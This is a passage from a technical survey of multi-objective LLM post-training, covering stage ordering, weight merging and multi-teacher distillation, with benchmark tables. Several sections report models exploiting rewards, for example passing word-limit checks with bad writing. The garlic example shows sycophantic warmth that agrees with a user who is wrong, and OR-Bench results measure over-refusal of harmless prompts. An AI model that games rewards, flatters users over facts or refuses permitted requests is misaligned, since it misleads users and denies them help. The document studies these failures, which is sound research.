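Little of the reasoning loss appears to come from the safety objective, since several of the experiments restored refusals without lowering reasoning scores. The loss depended mainly on the source of the training text and how much training changed the model's weights. A developer who sees a large drop in reasoning after safety training should therefore try different data or a method that changes the weights less before accepting less safety.

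Over-refusal has more to do with the objective, because the same words can come from someone with a harmful purpose or a harmless one. If the model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones, refusing more of the first means refusing more of the second. Better examples and a more capable model can make such cases less common, but when nothing in a request indicates its purpose, the developer has to decide which mistake is worse.

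Whether warmth conflicts with accuracy depends on what the developer means by warmth. If it requires validating the user's beliefs, it conflicts with accuracy whenever the user is wrong. If it means acknowledging the user's feelings, as the gentle correction does in the garlic example, the two are compatible, and the loss comes from what the model has learned to associate with a warm style. The extra errors on plain trivia questions suggest the second explanation, because answering those questions in a friendly tone does not require getting them wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. They tested neither, so it is unclear how much of the loss these changes would prevent.

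## The order of training stages and what later stages erase

When a developer trains on one objective after another, each new stage can undo earlier work. Under the covariance law, a stage that rewards only tone raises or lowers factuality according to factuality's covariance with tone. For the four replies to the garlic prompt, that covariance is about −0.10, so a tone-only step of the same size as the earlier blended one (η = 0.1) would lower average factuality by about 0.010. The blended step raised it by 0.017.

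This calculation covers only prompts that appear in the later stage. A mathematics stage has no prompts from frightened patients, so it can change the reply to the garlic prompt only through the weights that all prompts share, and the direction of that change is hard to predict. Whether sequential training is safe therefore depends on how similar the stages' prompts are and whether their rewards conflict. Developers who have tried it have reached opposite conclusions.

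### Nvidia's cascade

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's recipe for giving each domain its own stage of reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, the model trains in sequence on human preferences, following precise instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. The preference stage uses a reward model, and the next three use programs that check the response.

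One argument for separate stages is speed. A program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, but it has to run a coding answer against tests. On eight servers, checking one batch of 1,024 coding responses took 1,172 seconds, and running the checks in parallel with other work reduced this to 416 seconds. If a batch mixes the two domains and the update waits for every score, the model can't train on the mathematics responses until the code has run.

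Separate stages also let developers choose settings for each domain. Responses could be up to 12,000 tokens long in the preference stage, 24,000 and later 40,000 in mathematics, and 48,000 in programming. The researchers sampled mathematics and programming responses at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied.

The penalty for mixing languages had to differ between mathematics and programming. In mathematics, a mixed-language response got −1, below the 0 for an ordinary wrong answer. The same penalty hurt programming performance, so mixed-language responses there get 0. The researchers think the likely reason is that when every program in a group is wrong, penalizing some of them with −1 gives the others a positive advantage, and training then reinforces those wrong programs.

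The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results at each stage of the recipe. ArenaHard uses a judge to compare answers to difficult user requests, and IFEval tests whether the model follows constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from real software projects.

| After the stage for | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
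|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| Human preferences | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

The model kept most of what it learned in each stage through the later ones. The AIME score fell by 1.8 points after the mathematics stage, and ArenaHard ended 2.2 points below its peak. The preference stage raised the programming score by 10.5 points, more than the programming stage did, although it contained no programming contest problems. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to less verbose and repetitive responses, which leave more of the token limit for useful reasoning.

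The exception is the IFEval score, which fell by almost 21 points in the preference stage. Many of the stage's prompts resembled those in IFEval, and its reward model gave higher scores to qualities that people like even when they conflicted with a strict constraint. The next stage raised the score above the SFT model's, but a developer who had stopped after the preference stage would have released a model much worse than the SFT model at following precise instructions.

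### Why so little was lost

Wang and colleagues give several reasons why their model forgot so little. In supervised training, the data no longer includes examples from the previous domain unless the developer adds them back, and each new example trains the model to reproduce a fixed text. The safety tax described earlier came from supervised stages of this kind. In reinforcement learning, old behaviours keep appearing in the model's own responses, and training does not discourage those that still earn reward. The rewards for mathematics, code and instruction following also overlap, since all three favour accurate, relevant answers.

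This argument works best for skills that the new stage still uses. Careful reasoning earns reward in both mathematics and programming, but neither stage samples replies to someone who is frightened of their doctor, so its scores will not show whether those replies get worse.

Forgetting is a concern even within one domain. After each pass through the data in the mathematics stage, the researchers dropped the problems that the model had solved every time. They then put each dropped problem back with a probability of 1%, because the model might otherwise forget how to solve them.

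The researchers also reduced conflicts by removing mathematics and competitive programming prompts from the preference stage, because the reward model scored those answers less reliably than a program did. In an early experiment that left the mathematics prompts in, performance on AIME 2025 dropped by 2%. They ordered the stages from general to specialised so that broad training on style would not overwrite narrow skills.

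Wang and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting can still happen when two rewards sharply conflict, especially on similar prompts, such as when one stage rewards concise answers and another rewards detailed, step-by-step reasoning. The scores after each stage show that this cascade lost little, but not whether mixing the same prompts in one run would have done better.

In early experiments, the instruction stage lowered the model's scores for human preference because its reward could be earned with bad writing. For example, a program that checks whether a summary is under 300 words gives full marks to a badly written summary of 200 words. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table can answer with or without reasoning first, and the researchers ran its instruction stage only in the mode without reasoning. They suspected that in this mode the model was less likely to produce poor text that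 merely passed the check. The training still carried over to the mode with reasoning, in which the model scored 85.3 on IFEval.

For models that always reason first, they put the earlier objective back into the reward:

r = 1 + σ(z) if the response meets the constraints, and 0 otherwise.

Here z is the preference score, standardised within the group, and σ is the logistic function. A compliant response gets 1.73 if its preference score is one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it is one below. A non-compliant response gets 0, however well written it is. So even this strongly sequential recipe used a gated blend where two stages conflicted most.

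### Why instruction following moved to the front

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Nvidia's Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the order from the previous version. They put instruction following first and moved the preference stage after both joint training on several domains and a distillation step. They argue that no order suits every model, because the right one depends on how the model behaves when each stage begins.

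Their main reason is that instruction training can lower human preference scores, while the new preference stage has a negligible effect on instruction following. A later preference stage can therefore restore those scores with little harm to instruction following. In the first version, by contrast, the preference stage lowered IFEval by 20.7 points, while the instruction stage lowered ArenaHard by only 2.1. When Wang and colleagues trained instruction following before preferences, they got much worse results.

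Both choices fit the rule that stage A should come before stage B if A harms B's objective more than B harms A's. Under this rule, the better order can change whenever a reward changes. In the first version, one reward model produced a single score, and Wang and colleagues had suggested that a large generative reward model might respect strict constraints better. The second version uses a generative reward model, but its base model, supervised data and training tasks also changed, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of the reward model.

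Because the preference stage came later, Yang and colleagues could simplify the instruction stage. They dropped the preference score from its reward and trained only in the reasoning mode, which gave higher accuracy on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following. The stage took about 180 steps and brought the model to 83.1% on IFBench. The finished model scored 82.9%, so the later stages erased almost nothing. They also moved the stage earlier because it produced a good teacher for the distillation step, which the next section describes.

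The second version is also less strictly sequential. After the instruction stage, a single stage of about 70 steps mixes multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output. The researchers combined these tasks because the mixture did not lower any of their benchmark scores and because responses in all three took a similar time to generate and check.

Some forgetting remained despite careful ordering. Yang and colleagues saw scores fluctuate noticeably as they added training environments. Some stages with program-checked rewards shortened the model's reasoning, which can hurt its performance in mathematics. The best teacher they found for restoring its mathematical ability was the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

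### Choosing an order from measured transfer

Developers can also measure how training in one domain affects the others before they choose an order. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to act for a user in six settings, including price haggling, a job interview and calendar scheduling. They first trained a specialist in each setting and tested each one in all six.

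Transfer depended on the structure of the tasks. Training on one game improved performance on others with a similar structure, and training on one broad game with several issues to negotiate helped in nearly all the settings. Some structurally isolated games showed no transfer. Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than the other, so the order matters. If training on task A improves performance on task B, but training on B harms performance on A, a developer loses less by starting with B.

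Hua and colleagues used these measurements to order the stages of a cascade. The resulting model averaged a utility (how well the outcome served the user) of 0.627 across the six settings, slightly above GPT-4.1 at 0.625 and GPT-5.2 at 0.613. This shows that one small model can be trained in six stages and remain competitive in all six settings, but a comparison with larger models doesn't measure how much the order contributed. The method also takes more compute as domains are added, because each one needs its own training run and a full set of evaluations.

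### Chat then mathematics, and mathematics then chat

Cai and colleagues, whose modular projection method appears earlier, compared sequential and mixed training. In the sequential runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 8,500 mathematics problems and about 7,500 chat prompts, with two passes through each set, and tested both orders. The mixed run used both sets in equal proportion, with the same batch size and total number of steps. They repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with easier mathematics problems.

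The chat average below includes WildBench, a set of real user requests scored from −100 to 100, so the average can be negative. The overall average also covers instruction following, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Training | Mathematics | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 | – |
| | Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 42.4 |
| | Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
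| | Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| | Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat only | 5.0 | 29.2 | 18.9 |
| | Mathematics, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| | Chat, then mathematics | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
| | Mixed | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |

On both models, mixed training had an overall score between those of the two orders. The better order beat mixing by about two points on each model, but it was chat first on Qwen and mathematics first on Llama. If a developer had used Qwen's better order on Llama, the model would have scored 6.4 points lower than with the other order and lost almost all of the chat ability it gained in the first stage.

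The chat reward included a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. The researchers reset that reference at the start of each stage in sequential training, but kept the original model as the reference throughout mixed training. Sequential training could therefore move the model further from the original for the same penalty, which complicates the comparison.

Cai and colleagues identify two ways in which one training stage interferes with another. The first is forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill. On Qwen, training on mathematics after chat lowered the chat score from 47.9 to 41.0, while training on chat after mathematics lowered the mathematics score only from 61.3 to 60.0. The second, which they call rigidity, is that an earlier stage can limit what a later one teaches. After chat training, the original model scored 47.9 on chat, but the model already trained on mathematics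 scored only 38.3, a gap of 9.6 points. For the opposite order, they report a gap of 1.3 points in mathematics, although their detailed scores of 61.3 and 60.4 imply 0.9.

Cai and colleagues attribute the rigidity to low entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Mathematics training usually lowered entropy and chat training usually raised it. A low-entropy model gives similar responses when it is sampled repeatedly on the same prompt, so GRPO has fewer differences between responses to learn from. A model trained on chat first gives more varied responses when mathematics training begins, so it is more likely to find a good solution. They therefore recommend training first on domains that keep entropy high.

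The entropy curves are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not change entropy on its own to test it. Llama also showed no rigidity in chat. After mathematics training it reached 31.0, slightly more than with chat training alone. Llama's main problem was forgetting, which an entropy-based order does not address.

The 9.6-point gap also looks larger than it is, because the chat scores cover a much wider range than the mathematics scores. On Qwen, the two models trained on a single domain differ by 44.6 points on chat and 6.5 on mathematics. Dividing each loss by the difference for that domain puts the losses on a common scale.

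| Loss on Qwen2.5-7B | Points | Share of the difference between single-domain models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat forgotten during mathematics training | 6.9 | 15% |
| Mathematics forgotten during chat training | 1.3 | 20% |
| Chat not learned after mathematics training | 9.6 | 22% |
| Mathematics not learned after chat training | 0.9 | 14% |

On this scale, rigidity is still worse when mathematics comes first, but forgetting is no longer worse for chat. The mathematics figures are also fragile. With chat training first, Qwen scored slightly higher than with mathematics training alone on two of the three mathematics benchmarks. The whole 0.9 gap comes from the third benchmark, AIME, where it amounts to about one problem out of 30.

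The length of the last stage also mattered. After four passes through the chat data and two through the mathematics data, Qwen scored 61.6 on mathematics and 47.2 on chat, close to the best single-domain results in both. Two more passes through the mathematics data lowered chat to 40.3 and mathematics to 60.0. A developer who tested both domains during the last stage could have stopped before these losses.

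With instruction following as a third domain, the choice of order became more dangerous.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, mathematics, instructions | 59.9 | 31.5 | 39.2 | 40.3 |
| Mathematics, chat, instructions | 0.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Mixed | 59.3 | 49.3 | 33.2 | 44.6 |

Mixing beat both of the orders tested, mainly because it preserved chat performance. The order that ended with chat and then instructions left the model with almost no correct mathematics answers. The order that started with chat and ended with instruction following was best at instruction following, which suggests that a developer who cares most about one domain may still gain by training on it last.

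Adjusting the mixture did not fully solve the problem either. When mathematics made up 90% of the batch, the model still did worse on mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the conflicting gradients that their projection method is designed to remove.

### Keeping every domain in every stage

Several developers of large models have decided against single-domain stages. The Chinese company MiniMax (2026) mixes reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general prompts in every stage of reinforcement learning for its M2 series. It argues that training only on agent tasks risks erasing the model's reasoning and general knowledge, and that when a model trains on one domain after another, gains in one erode performance in another. Mixing the four domains means that every update reflects all of them.

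MiniMax still changes the training mix over time, with more reasoning and general prompts in early stages and more coding and agent tasks in later ones. The problems also become harder and the permitted context longer, at a different pace in each domain. This resembles Nvidia's progression from general to specialised training, except that MiniMax never drops a domain.

The Korean company SK Telecom took a similar approach to its 688-billion-parameter model, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Every stage of reinforcement learning trains instruction following, human preference and tool use together, and later stages add safety. When the company trained one capability alone, the model often learned to exploit that capability's reward while getting worse at behaviours the stage did not cover.

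Joint training can counteract both problems. Suppose the preference judge scores long answers higher. In a preference-only stage, nothing in the reward discourages longer answers. If the same batch also contains instructions with word limits, padding lowers the reward on those prompts, and because the weights are shared, this may reduce padding elsewhere. The effect is indirect, however, because a longer answer still scores better on a preference prompt with no word limit.

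Between stages, SK Telecom also tests checkpoints, finds the weakest behaviours, creates data to address them and changes each dataset's share of the mixture. This lets it respond to a weakness by changing the next mixture, whereas a developer running a cascade can only add or repeat a stage. SK Telecom uses GDPO to combine the different rewards for a response.

DeepSeek also ended V3.2's training with a single mixed run, although it had distilled separate specialists beforehand. MiniMax and SK Telecom both say they learned from experience to train jointly, and they give reasons but no measurements. Their models show that joint training works at scale, but Cai and colleagues' smaller experiment is better evidence about which approach loses less.

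### Adding criteria one at a time

Developers can also add objectives gradually without dropping earlier ones. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *STAGE* with 15 criteria, including accuracy, candour, creativity and ethical compliance. A large language model scored every response on all 15, but only the active criteria counted towards the reward. One more criterion became active at each transition.

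The researchers choose the order by first training briefly on all 15 criteria. A criterion counts as difficult if its score rises little or fluctuates a lot, and difficult criteria enter training first. In their runs, creativity, reasoning quality and numerical sensitivity were the hardest. Helpfulness and ethical compliance were among the easiest, so they entered last.

The method adds a new criterion when the scores on all the active ones are stable. For each active criterion, it measures how far the latest batch's average score falls below the best average so far in the stage. Both this shortfall and the sum of the shortfalls over recent batches must be small. If the scores don't stabilize within a maximum number of steps, which was 100 in the main experiments, the next criterion enters anyway. A score that is still rising has no shortfall, so a criterion can pass the test before the model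 has finished learning it.

The active scores, each between 0 and 1, are then combined with weights that favour the lower ones:

wᵢ = exp(1 − rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(1 − rⱼ).

If a response scores 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for helpfulness, accuracy gets a weight of 0.65 and helpfulness a weight of 0.35. The reward is then 0.41, compared with 0.50 under equal weights.

Tong and colleagues compared this method with two rewards that cover all 15 criteria from the start. One is a single overall score from the judge, and the other is the equal-weight average of 15 separate scores. They also adapted a method that trains in 15 separate stages. The table gives averages over 16 benchmarks, then averages that leave out the two from OR-Bench. One OR-Bench benchmark uses toxic prompts, and the other uses harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

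| Training | Qwen3-0.6B, all 16 | Qwen3-0.6B, other 14 | Llama3-8B, all 16 | Llama3-8B, other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.8 | 34.4 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| One overall score | 39.3 | 40.7 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Equal-weight average | 39.2 | 40.9 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| Separate stages, easy to hard | 6.6 | 6.5 | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| Gradual admission | 44.8 | 40.3 | 62.9 | 60.6 |

Gradual admission had the highest average on both models, by more than five points. Nearly all of that lead came from the two OR-Bench tests. Without them, gradual admission was slightly behind both joint rewards on Qwen and about one point ahead on Llama. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small mean little.

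The OR-Bench gains are still large and relevant to safety. On the harmless prompts, where a higher score means fewer refusals, Qwen scored 63.9 with gradual admission and 5.5 with the single overall score. On the toxic prompts, it scored 89.0 and 54.3, respectively. Gradual admission therefore improved results on both sets of prompts, although improving one usually worsens the other.

Timing may have had little to do with the improvement. A version with the adaptive weights but without the stability tests or the measured order already scored 88.2 on the toxic prompts and 51.5 on the harmless ones. Tong and colleagues did not test the same adaptive weights with all 15 criteria included from the start, a comparison that would have separated the effect of adding criteria gradually from the effect of the weighting. Raising the weight of whichever score is lowest could explain most of the improvement,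 because a response that is only safe or only useful then gets a much lower reward.

The two joint rewards performed almost identically, so in this experiment a developer gained little by asking for 15 scores and averaging them.

The results for separate stages are weaker evidence against sequential training than they appear, because the comparison was crude. Tong and colleagues divided the data by source as a proxy for criterion, and used a form of DPO instead of the reinforcement learning in their own method. On several tests with two possible labels, the Qwen model's score fell from about 50 to below 10. Guessing would still get about half of these right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable labels. Its score on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended answers, rose from 3.3 to 6.1. Hard-to-easy stages did even worse on average, at 5.2 on Qwen and 14.8 on Llama. These runs show that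 training in 15 isolated stages can go badly wrong, but they are little guide to how a cascade of five carefully chosen stages would perform.

### Why the results disagree

The successful and unsuccessful sequences differ most clearly in how similar their rewards are. Nvidia trained on programming after mathematics, and both stages rewarded correct solutions after long reasoning. Cai and colleagues alternated between a program that checked mathematical answers and a reward model that scored chat, which encourage different styles. Nvidia's largest drop in performance also came where a reward model scored responses to prompts similar to those in a test of strict instructions. Sequential training therefore seems safest when a later stage still rewards what an earlier one taught.

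The starting model also matters. Nvidia began its cascade after extensive supervised training, so the model could already format an answer. Cai and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, which had to learn a format and a skill at once. In one preliminary test, they rewarded only correctness during the mathematics stage, and mathematics scores dropped sharply during chat training. When they also required a strict format, mathematics scores kept rising through the chat stage. Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a loss of format, which supervised training could have prevented. A similar failure might explain the score of 0.9 with three domains, but the researchers do not give a cause.

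Joint recipes also differ in what they mix. SK Telecom left mathematics and coding out of its reinforcement learning because it considered other capabilities better suited to that method. This avoided much of the mismatch in response length and checking time that led Nvidia to separate those domains. MiniMax included both, but built a scheduling system that keeps short responses from waiting for long ones. A team without such a system has a practical reason to prefer stages, even if mixing would produce a slightly better model.

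None of these sequences trained factuality, safety and tone one after another, so forgetting may not be as low when those are the stages. On the garlic prompt, a tone judge and a factuality judge would give conflicting scores to the same four replies, which is closer to Nvidia's conflict between preferences and instructions than to its move from mathematics to code. A developer who still wanted a final stage for tone could use Nvidia's remedy and count the tone score only for replies that pass a factuality check. A warm reply agreeing that garlic is working would then get no reward.

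## Training separate specialists and merging them into one model

Training in stages can erase what the model learned earlier because every stage changes the same weights. A developer can avoid this by training a separate copy of the model on each objective, so that training for tone doesn't change the weights trained for factuality. Users still need one model, so the developer must then merge the copies. The two main methods are averaging the copies' weights and training another copy to imitate them, and many recent recipes use both.

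### Averaging the weights

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a merge that needs no further training. They start several copies from the same fine-tuned model, train each on a different reward, and average the results parameter by parameter:

merged weights = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ.

Here θᵢ is the full set of weights of specialist i, and the coefficients λ add up to 1. If a parameter is 0.30 in one specialist and 0.10 in another, a 50–50 merge sets it to 0.20 and a 75–25 merge sets it to 0.25.

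Merging specialists lets the developer change the mix after training. Trying five weightings of a blended reward takes five training runs, whereas training two specialists takes two. The developer can then merge the specialists in any number of proportions and test each mixture on sample prompts.

Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, to summarise news, using one reward model that favoured complete summaries and another that assessed factuality. They compared the merged models with a series of models trained on blended rewards, measuring how far each set of results fell short of an ideal point, so lower is better. On news, the merged models scored 0.367 and the blended ones 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. Merging was about as good as blending, and its main advantage was needing fewer runs. The experiment is especially relevant to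 factuality and tone because both rewards scored the same responses.

Averaging can also fail badly. Suppose a model outputs the product of its two parameters, and the correct output is 1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both correct, but their average is (0, 0), which outputs 0. Settings that are close together are safer to average. For example, (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) both output 0.99, and their average, (1, 1), outputs 1.

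Rame and colleagues' method relies on the merged model scoring at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. If two specialists score 0.8 and 0.4 for factuality, a 50–50 merge should score at least 0.6. This held in their experiments. They attribute it to the specialists starting from the same weights, which keeps their final weights close together. It does not hold for networks trained separately from scratch.

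### Merging more often

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) describes a method that includes both rewarded soups and blended rewards as special cases. It trains each specialist for m steps, averages them, restarts every specialist from the average and repeats. If m is the length of the whole run, it merges the specialists only once, which produces a rewarded soup.

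If m is 1, the method is the same as training on a blended reward. From shared weights θ, one step of size η takes specialist i to θ − ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of its loss. Averaging the specialists with weights wᵢ gives

θ − η(w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ),

which is exactly one step on the weighted sum of the losses. In this setting, the choice between separate and blended training is a choice of how long the specialists train before they are brought back together.

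Ghari and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how far the merged model can fall short of the best compromise, which is higher when the objectives conflict more. Longer separate training raises one part of the limit and can lower another, so they suggest a moderate m may work best. Their proof assumes a simple, bowl-shaped loss, which language models do not have, so a developer would still have to find m by experiment.

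### How a student learns from several teachers

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation replaces averaging with imitation. The specialists become teachers, their weights stay fixed, and only the student changes. Each update has four steps:

1. The student generates a response to a prompt.
2. A routing rule selects a teacher for that prompt.
3. The teacher reads the student's response and, at each position, computes the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token.
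4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The usual loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

Suppose the student is answering the garlic prompt and has written only "Garlic". To keep the example small, assume that the next token must be "won't" or "will". The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

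0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. It reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

A version that needs less computation uses only the token the student wrote and gives it an advantage of log q − log p. In the example, the advantage is 0.59 for "won't" and −1.61 for "will". Their average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.51, the negative of the full divergence. This version therefore estimates the same quantity, but with more noise.

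Both versions give each token its own signal, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a response contains one false sentence, a good teacher can make the start of that sentence less likely without penalizing the rest of the response. Distillation also doesn't need to compare responses within a group, so the student can learn from a single response to each prompt.

Beam, Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 all omit rewards from this stage. No formula weighs factuality against tone while the student trains, but the conflict remains in the routing rule, because sending a whole prompt to one teacher gives that teacher's objective all the weight on that prompt. The student learns to correct the user if the garlic prompt goes to a teacher trained for accuracy, and to agree if it goes to one trained only for warmth.

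### Beam's two teachers

Reflection AI used Beam's agentic and alignment experts as teachers and routed prompts between them by type, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The table shows the probability that each teacher supervised a response.

| Type of prompt | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics, coding, terminal tasks and search | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use, reasoning-only data | 100% | 0% |
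| Tool use, mixed data | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following | 50% | 50% |
| Questions grounded in supplied material, and long contexts | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation, knowledge calibration, model identity and safety | 0% | 100% |

The student generated eight responses to each prompt, and the system chose a teacher separately for each response. If a prompt had a 50–50 split, each teacher therefore supervised about four of its responses.

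The student started from the model used before either specialist's post-training. The company first fine-tuned the student on both specialists' supervised data and on responses sampled from the finished specialists, which brought its performance close to theirs. On-policy distillation, using 4,096 responses per step, then closed most of the remaining gap.

The table gives a selection of the results. A dash means that the teacher did not supervise that kind of task.

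| Benchmark | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Merged student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.2 | – | 90.0 |
| τ³ Banking (tool use) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR (long contexts) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
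| AA-Omniscience (factual recall and calibration) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The student beat the agentic teacher on six of the ten benchmarks in coding, mathematics and science, and never trailed it by more than 3.2 points. On AA-Omniscience, the benchmark most relevant to factuality, the agentic teacher scored close to zero, but learning from it did not erase the calibration that the student learned from the alignment teacher. The merge changed how readily the model refused requests, as described earlier. The next section covers Reflection AI's test of prompts that combine both teachers' kinds of task.

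Beam's recipe separates agentic work from alignment, but the student learned factuality, safety and tone from the alignment teacher, which had been trained on all three together in one reinforcement learning run. The results compare the student only with its teachers, so they cannot show whether a single run on all the tasks would have done worse.

### Fast merging, after the teachers exist

Distillation can take far fewer steps than the reinforcement learning it replaces. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues used three teachers that came from the same supervised checkpoint: one for mathematics, one for human preferences and one for a mixture of other tasks. They compared distillation with preference training on two parts of ArenaHard, starting both from the same model.

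| Training | Steps | Difficult prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Preference training | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Preference training | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

After 52 steps, distillation was almost five points ahead of the 160-step preference run on difficult prompts and level with it on creative writing. Yang and colleagues normally used 512 responses per step for distillation and 2,048 for preference training. If they used these settings for the comparison, distillation needed about a twelfth as many responses.

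These figures don't include training the teacher. The preference teacher had already gone through its own preference training, so distillation still depended on that training. Distillation's speed is most useful when the teachers already exist, or when a developer wants to repeat the merge with different routing.

In a run on mathematics alone, distillation also worked quickly, raising the student's AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25. The one-point difference is about a third of a problem on a 30-problem test, so it is weaker evidence than the ArenaHard results.

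### How developers divide the teachers

Most developers divide their teachers by task, but some also train separate teachers for different parts of alignment. The South Korean company Upstage trained twelve specialist teachers for Solar Open 2, a 250-billion-parameter model. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), three cover reasoning, five cover agents and tools, and four cover preference and alignment. The last four specialise in instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention.

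Motif Technologies, another Korean company, took a different approach in *Motif 3* (2026), which describes seven teachers for a model with 314 billion parameters. One chat teacher covers dialogue quality, instruction following and safety. Another handles abstention and long-document reasoning. The company divided the work this way because its judges varied greatly in speed and in the spread of their scores, and to keep failures on unrelated rewards from becoming entangled.

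| Model | Teachers | Teacher for abstention | Teacher for safety | Teacher for conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 2 | Alignment | Alignment | Alignment |
| Motif 3 | 7 | Long context and abstention | Chat | Chat |
| Solar Open 2 | 12 | Abstention | Safety | Human preference |

These divisions can also affect when the merged model abstains. Motif's abstention teacher received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial answer, 0.333 for not attempting an answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Leaving partial answers aside, answering had the higher expected reward when the model was more than one-third likely to be right. Beam's threshold was one-half. Motif's chat teacher had no such reward, so whether the student learns this threshold on a conversational prompt that contains a factual question depends on whether the routing rule treats the prompt as chat.

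Solar Open 2 comes closest to having separate teachers for factuality, safety and tone, although abstention is only one part of factuality. Each prompt went to one teacher. In a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation, judges preferred Solar Open 2 on 44.1% of turns and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 26.6%. This shows the finished model was competitive, but the two models differ in far more than how their teachers were divided.

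Upstage decided against adding a reward to the distillation loss because each teacher's probabilities already reflected the reward it had trained on. Without the reward, the company needed only one response per prompt and didn't have to set a weight for the reward, and the student had no reward to exploit. This choice also somewhat limited the student's potential to surpass its teachers. The student can still inherit bad habits that a teacher learned by exploiting its own reward.

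KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five teachers, four for coding and agent tasks and one for general knowledge. The developers chose distillation because averaging weights or fine-tuning on one domain after another often improved one ability but weakened another. In long tasks, however, as the student's text grew, it could become unlike anything in the teacher's training data, which made the teacher's probabilities unreliable.

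The student was first fine-tuned on the teachers' responses. During distillation, each token counted for less when the student's and teacher's lists of most likely next tokens overlapped less at that position. If the overlap stayed low for long enough, the rest of the response had no effect on the update. This can keep poor teacher guidance out of training, but it also discards supervision where student and teacher disagree most.

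### Memory and computing costs

Running several large teachers takes a lot of compute and memory. Solar Open 2 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, and storing a probability for each one at every position takes about 26 gigabytes for even a small part of a batch. Upstage instead sends the teacher's internal representation of each position, which is 48 times smaller, and reconstructs the probabilities in pieces. Beam uses a similar method, as does DeepSeek-V4, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. DeepSeek-V4 also distils over the full vocabulary. Motif 3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 avoid most of this memory use by scoring only the sampled token.

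Twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters would not fit together on the available processors. Upstage therefore keeps one teacher loaded at a time, holds copies of all twelve in ordinary memory and groups responses by teacher to reduce swapping. Because each response has only one teacher, adding teachers does not increase the computation needed to score a batch, but each new teacher is another specialist to train, test and store.

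### When averaging does most of the work

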